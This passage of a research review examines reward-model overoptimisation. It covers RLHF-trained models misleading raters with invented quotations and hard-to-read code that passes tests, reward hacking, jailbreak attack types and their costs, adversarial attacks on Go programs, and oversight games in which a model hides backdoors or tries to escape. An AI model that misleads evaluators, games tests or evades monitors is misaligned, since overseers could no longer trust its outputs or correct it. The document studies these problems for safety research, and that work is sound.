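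The researchers limited each alteration to a straight-line distance of 30 from the original image. Two typical photographs are about 130 apart, and random changes of size 30 rarely affect what people see. Alterations designed against an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but those designed against a robust network changed people's answers about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Varying the viewing time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

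Some of the learning gap remained, because people typically needed an alteration about twice as large as the robust network did to be affected equally. But the change matters for the dispute because people also made many of the robust network's mistakes, unlike those of the ordinary network.

Suppose an alteration makes a photograph of a dog look like a cat to nearly everyone, and the network also answers "cat". Whether that answer is a mistake depends on the criterion C. If C is "what people see at a glance", the answer is right and the learning gap is zero, but if C is "which animal stood in front of the camera", people and network are both wrong. Reward models usually have something like the first criterion. Making a reward model more robust brings its scores closer to people's judgements, including the mistaken ones, and an optimiser can then score highly with outputs that fool people.

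### Optimising against human judgement

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this in text. Language models answered questions about long stories and wrote short programs. Training used automatic stand-ins for human approval, because asking people to rate every output would have been too expensive. A reward model, trained either on judgements about this task or on general chat preferences, scored the answers. Programs were scored on whether they passed the two simplest tests. People then had three minutes per answer and ten per program to judge whether outputs from before and after training were correct.

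| Task and stand-in | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The trained models got better at defending wrong answers, for instance by inventing quotations and statistics. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the rater wrote. Raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

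The finding about questions is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received no part of the story. The language model could rarely learn the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it, so there was little to reward except a persuasive argument.

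Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. They had also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. When they kept those changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only this set-up and didn't repeat the study with human raters.

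*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that training software commonly shortens texts, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters with too little time to check a long document. The critics answer that the raters in the earlier studies had other ways to check an argument.

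Both accounts attribute the fault to something other than the network's robustness. Adversarial training wouldn't let a reward model check an answer against a story it can't see. Giving it the story changes what it can judge, so this repair changes the criterion. The results also resemble those from impossible coding tests, where models that couldn't succeed honestly often found another way to pass.

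The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Here too, the fix would be more thorough tests, because the trained model's programs did pass the simple ones.

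*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test involving an online marketplace, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and statements that were true but misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems. They doubt only that these experiments measured how often ordinary training with paid annotators produces it.

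A rater would reject gibberish at a glance but can miss an invented quotation in three minutes of checking. The people who supplied the correct answers for the story questions had no time limit. A reward model that perfectly predicted three-minute verdicts would still approve the invented quotation, while one trained on untimed verdicts, with access to the story, could learn to reject it.

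## What happens when evaluator and optimiser both improve?

Experiments on hardened evaluators mostly kept the optimiser fixed, but in practice developers improve both. They train larger reward models on more comparisons, and the language models trained against these reward models become better at getting high scores. The four positions imply different results, even if the written standard never changes.

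| Position | Only the evaluator improves | Only the optimiser improves | Both improve in step | Both improve, and the evaluator learns from the optimiser's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge instantiation (narrow reading) | Nonsense stops scoring well, but outputs that exploit an omission still do | Outputs become more extreme | Exploits continue, and more of them meet the criterion | Exploits of the same omission return |
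| Non-robustness | Exploits become rarer | Exploits become more common | The result depends on which improves faster | Exploits die out |
| Selection for error | Value peaks later and higher if the heaviest-tailed error shrinks | Value rises, levels off or falls, depending on the tails | The result depends on how fast the tails shrink | Only errors that show up in the labels shrink |
| Fault in maximising an evaluation | Training improves, but an agent that seeks high grades can still fool the evaluator | An agent that seeks high grades finds worse exploits | That agent stays ahead | New exploits replace old ones unless the agent stops seeking grades |

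Improving only the optimiser does little to distinguish the positions, because most of them imply that it will do harm. On the narrow reading, improving only the evaluator can backfire, as in the earlier example of a network that happened to give invented endings lower scores. The last two cases distinguish the positions best, because they show whether exploits return and, if so, what kind.

### How reward-model size affects overoptimisation

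Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements in 2022, using GPT-3 models. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human labellers and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They set aside a tenth of these pairs for testing and used the rest to train reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each of these reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

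Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and let R be the average gold score, which starts at 0. For best-of-n sampling, the results fitted the formula

R = d(a − bd)

Here a is the rate at which quality initially rises, and b measures how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions at n = 60,000.

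The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b), and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller b. If a is 1 and a better reward model lowers b from 1/4 to 1/6, the peak moves from d = 2 to d = 3 and the gold score there rises from 1 to 1.5.

| d | Samples n | Gold score, b = 1/4 | Gold score, b = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
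| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 | 1.33 |

The better reward model raises the best achievable score by half and lets the developer draw about 150 times as many samples before quality falls. But quality still peaks, so drawing 24 million samples would give a worse result than stopping at 22,000.

The peak would disappear only if b reached zero. Gao and colleagues found that b fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's size. If that trend continued, b would eventually reach zero, but we can't tell from their data whether it would continue that far.

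Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different formula, R = d(a − b log d). The value of a hardly depended on the reward model's size, while b again fell as the model grew. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to off-distribution failures and interpret its decline as robustness gradually improving. This gives the non-robustness account some support, but their set-up excludes specification gaps.

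Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same, so it did not exploit the reward model noticeably more. One explanation they offer is that a larger policy only imitates human demonstrations more accurately. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model was capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model. They warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

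Retraining the reward model during optimisation should help. If developers divide the total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. With a = 1 and b = 1/2, the peak is at d = 2.7 for one reward model and d = 10.9 for four. The calculation assumes a and b stay the same from one stage to the next and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the stages become too short.

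### Later measurements

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of more training data, except that reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

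They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

Their theory limits the gain to at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), however large the KL budget. Here σ is the spread of quality among responses, p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and M is the number of comparisons. If p is 1%, the limit is 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5σ with a million, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by only 37%.

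The result is more encouraging for developers who want the evaluator to keep pace with the optimiser. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows like log M, and in best-of-n sampling KL grows like log n, so the number of samples a developer can safely draw should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about responses it doesn't include. Real reward models do generalise to other responses, but the square-root-logarithmic pattern still fitted them.

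*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides further evidence that accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well an evaluator withstands optimisation. The paper studies language models that read two stories and judge which is better, some immediately and others after reasoning. These judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and learned from the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, which had itself learned from votes on Reddit.

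At every size, the judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often than those that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained against the immediate judges reached a higher peak Elo rating from the gold judge. When the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained against the immediate judge peaked at 961. The one trained against the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460, below the 542 reached with a reasoning judge that had received no special training.

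The gold judge also answered immediately and was trained in the same way as the immediate judges, so it may have shared some of their errors. The reasoning and immediate judges also differed in training method, and a small follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive. A safer finding is that larger immediate judges kept improving the stories, even when they were bigger than the policy they trained. This agrees with Gao and colleagues on the value of a larger evaluator, but casts doubt on their tentative suggestion that reward models with equal test loss would be equally robust.

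In other recent results, scale also helps but doesn't end the problem. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two reward designs for models that process images as well as text, at several model sizes. It reports that larger models hacked the reward less, but the rate was still 11.9% at 32 billion parameters with the better design and clean data. With the worse design, the reward pointed in the wrong direction on average at every size. The narrow reading of edge instantiation predicts this for a flawed criterion, since a larger model can't correct the standard it is trained on.

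Overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train a policy on preference comparisons without first training a separate reward model to score outputs. *RePO* (2025) found that Gao and colleagues' type of formula fitted the results of one such method, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews earlier measurements, including a comparison in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter model under these methods.

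Optimisation doesn't always produce the familiar pattern in which true quality rises and then falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n sampling does no harm if every score is too high by the same amount. The harm depends on whether the error favours the outputs that optimisation selects, as the theorems about heavy tails also imply.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) comes closest to testing the predictions in the table's last column. It repeatedly retrained reward models with new feedback and optimised policies against them. Overoptimisation tended to decrease each round as the reward models approached the true preferences, although the gains became smaller. Restarting from the original policy each round was most reliable. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover if they had overoptimised early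 on, so correcting the evaluator doesn't always undo what a policy learned from the evaluator's errors.

### Superhuman Go programs still lose to simple tricks

Go is a good test of whether capability brings robustness, because the rules define winning exactly, which leaves no specification gap, and the best programs play far better than any human. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. An opponent that exploits the network's misjudgements is much like an optimiser that exploits a reward model.

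In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games. Yet amateurs can beat these opponents. Their main trick is to let KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group, then capture the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time, though people can easily learn to see it. Human experts have used the same trick, without a computer's help, to beat superhuman programs.

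Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was training on positions from the attack, which KataGo's developers had already begun. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's, to test whether the kind of network was causing the weakness.

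| Defence | Games lost to attacks already known | Games lost to the best new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 90% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

The amount of search differed between these tests, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But in each test, the program coped with the old attack and lost to a new one, usually a variant of the same trick with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. People barely notice these differences and find every variant about equally easy to defend against. The network seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea.

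The defences did increase the computing needed for attacks. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. One attacker, trained separately against the final defender using less than 5% of the defender's training computing, won 81% of games, but it won only 4% when the defender could search eight times as much. Another attacker, trained with 26% of the defender's computing, still won 42% of games with the defender at a much higher search level.

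These results count against the idea that ordinary progress will make evaluators robust. They also support Yudkowsky's view that more training of the same kind leaves errors that a search can find. An incomplete objective could not have caused the errors here. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might still become fully robust by defending against a large enough collection of attacks, since any fixed attack is easy to defend against. They also suggest training a program against many different opponents, because playing only against copies of itself may have left KataGo with a blind spot.

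### Model size and the cost of an attack

Results from experiments with language models are more mixed. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained classifiers with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters on tasks such as detecting spam. They then searched for short strings of text that would change a classifier's answer when added to its input.

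Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, one attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it fooled a model with 6.7 billion parameters more often than one less than a fiftieth of its size. Adversarial training worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds of it reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing.

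For every model size, however, the attacker could keep up using less computing. Suppose the computing needed for a successful attack grows as the square root of the computing used for defence. A defender who uses 100 times more then forces the attacker to use only 10 times more. Howe and colleagues found relationships of this general kind, in which the attacker's computing grew more slowly than the defender's. But the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If this continued, a large enough model would eventually take more computing to attack than to defend.

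The kind of attack also matters. Large models trained against strings at the end of the input could also resist strings inserted near the end, and did so better than small models. No model reliably resisted strings at the beginning of the input. Tamber and colleagues found similarly uneven protection in reward models.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much computation is needed for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. It compares three kinds of attack on models from the same family. The table gives the computation needed to succeed on half of the harmful requests, in trillions of operations, and the success rate after ten attempts.

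| Attack | Computing, 0.5 billion parameters | Computing, 7 billion parameters | Success, 0.5 billion | Success, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search for a string | 20 | 400 | 99% | 73% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 16 | 39 | 99% | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8 | 23 | 99% | 94% |

The cost of the gradient attack rose 20-fold, partly because it has to run a model 14 times larger. The templates' cost rose only 2.8-fold, and they still worked almost every time. An attacker can choose the cheapest method, so the defender's gain is closer to 2.8-fold.

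More training sometimes made a model easier to attack. In one family of models with 8 billion parameters, template attacks succeeded 50% of the time against the version trained only to imitate good answers. They succeeded 90% of the time after two further stages of training, first on preferences and then on automatically checked rewards. A different model, trained specifically for safety, resisted rewritten prompts better than its original version did, but the gradient attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%.

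Jailbreaks exploit weaknesses in the model that produces answers rather than in one that scores them, so they are indirect evidence about evaluators. They still show that "improvement" can mean different things, because a language model can gain capability, safety training and resistance to one attack while becoming more vulnerable to another.

### Whether human correction can keep up

Adam Gleave's group at FAR.AI, the research institute behind the Go attacks, has described three possible futures. Researchers might make AI robust before anyone builds transformative AI, only afterwards, or never. Transformative AI means systems that change society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

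The first future is the safest, but the group thought it unlikely without a new idea, given how little a decade of research had achieved. In the second, developers would have to train the first transformative systems with evaluators that those systems could exploit. The group compared this future to the history of cryptography, in which people broke nearly every cipher for decades until mathematicians developed some that have withstood serious attacks since. In the third, attack and defence would keep improving together without either side winning for good. The group pointed out that human-level intelligence does not stop people from falling for cults.

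Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that ordinary training with human feedback doesn't need a robust reward model. If a policy finds an exploit, people see it in the outputs and mark it down, and the developers retrain the reward model. The reward model only has to be right about outputs the current policy is likely to produce. On this view, poor robustness just reduces sample efficiency, so developers need more human labels. Larger models generally learn from fewer labels, so the problem should become easier.

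Gleave accepted much of this but thought the number of labels could become enormous. Suppose a reward model has 20 separate weaknesses, and an exploit can use any combination of them. The model might need only about 20 corrections, one per weakness, if it generalises well, but about a million if it has to see every combination. The Go programs look closer to the second case, since training on one kind of ring didn't protect them from slightly different ones. The language classifiers are more encouraging, because larger ones needed fewer examples.

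Human correction also depends on people recognising exploits, and hurried raters may miss them. It gives no protection if the task is too difficult for any human to judge, and Gleave expected this limit to matter more as developers train models to do things that people can't.

They also disagreed about how much harm a temporary exploit does. Greenblatt expected it to be mostly harmless, because a policy that exploits its reward model produces bad work, which developers would notice early and have a commercial reason to fix. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour, even briefly, might create a part of the model that works against its developers. Later corrections might remove that part or only make it harder to detect. He suggested returning the policy to an earlier version whenever people find an exploit, then retraining it with the corrected reward model. The study of repeated retraining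 partly supports this suggestion, since restarting from the original policy worked more reliably than continuing from an overoptimised one.

Greenblatt mentioned direct alignment methods as another way to avoid the problem, because they don't use a separate reward model that a policy could exploit. The later finding that these methods also overoptimise weakens that argument. A policy can drift from what people want whenever it learns too much from a limited set of comparisons, even without a separate reward model.

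Turner and Baker considered whether developers could make the actor and the grader more intelligent together, so that at each stage the actor is not yet able to fool the grader. This seems plausible because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. But they argued that judging isn't easier if the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to fool it. They saw no reason for the grader's position to improve as both became more intelligent.

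Greenblatt's argument is about a training algorithm that changes a policy gradually while people watch its outputs, whereas Turner and Baker had in mind a finished agent that wants a high grade. Human correction could work well against the algorithm and still fail against the agent, because the agent's first successful exploit might be designed to prevent further correction.

### Scaling laws for oversight

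Whether judging gets harder or easier as both sides improve is partly a measurable question. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models of varying ability play four games. In each, a Guard tries to catch or resist an opponent, which they call Houdini. They rated each model separately in the two roles, using Elo ratings in which the Guard's chance of winning is

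1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

G is the Guard's rating in the game and H is Houdini's. The Guard wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by people's ratings of them on the website Chatbot Arena. Within a certain range, skill in a role should rise in a straight line with general ability, and the two slopes determine who benefits when both sides improve. Suppose the Guard gains 1 point for every point of general ability and Houdini gains half a point. If they start level and both gain 200 points of general ability, the Guard ends up 100 points ahead and wins 64% of the time, or 36% if the slopes are reversed.

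| Game | Guard's task | Which side gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Guard |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Houdini |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Guard |

In three of the four games, equal improvement favours the overseer, which counts against a general version of Turner and Baker's doubt. The exception is Backdoor Code, the game most like checking a coding agent's work. Stronger models won that game more often because more of their flawed programs worked as intended, not because they hid the flaws better.

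The results are less encouraging when the overseer is much weaker. Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of success for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the success rates with the best number of steps were 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Even the Debate rate is only slightly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

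The models in these games acted deceptively because their instructions told them to, and they were not trained to win. A policy trained against an evaluator for thousands of steps might find weaknesses that a prompted model would miss. Chatbot Arena ratings are also a rough measure of ability. The slopes are therefore better evidence that the balance varies by task than that any particular task favours the overseer.

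### Observations that would separate the positions

Developers could help settle the dispute between Greenblatt and Gleave by recording how many labels it takes to correct each new exploit over several generations of models. If the number falls while optimisation becomes stronger, human correction is keeping up. If it stays level or rises, reward models are learning to reject particular exploits without learning what is wrong with them.

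Developers could also repeat the earlier check with careful raters after each round of retraining. If the narrow reading of edge instantiation is right, a growing share of the surviving exploits should meet the written standard. If the share stayed low, that would support Yudkowsky's view of the squiggles.

To test Turner and Baker's position, researchers would need to vary the policy's motive while keeping the amount of optimisation the same. They could compare a model that reasons about how to please its grader with one that reasons only about the task. If both find exploits equally often, the search causes the exploits regardless of motive. If only the first finds them, changing models' motives might help more than improving the grader.

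Gao and colleagues' design could measure both gaps at once if it had two gold models. One would score the intended value V, and the other would score a criterion C with a known omission, such as factual accuracy. Reward models of increasing size would learn only from the second. Researchers could calculate the learning gap, E − C, and the specification gap, C − V, for every optimised output. If E − C shrank almost to zero but V still fell under heavy optimisation, the omission would be the cause. If E − C stayed large in the highest-scoring outputs even as the reward models improved, the network would be the cause. The same data would show which of the two errors has the heavier tail.
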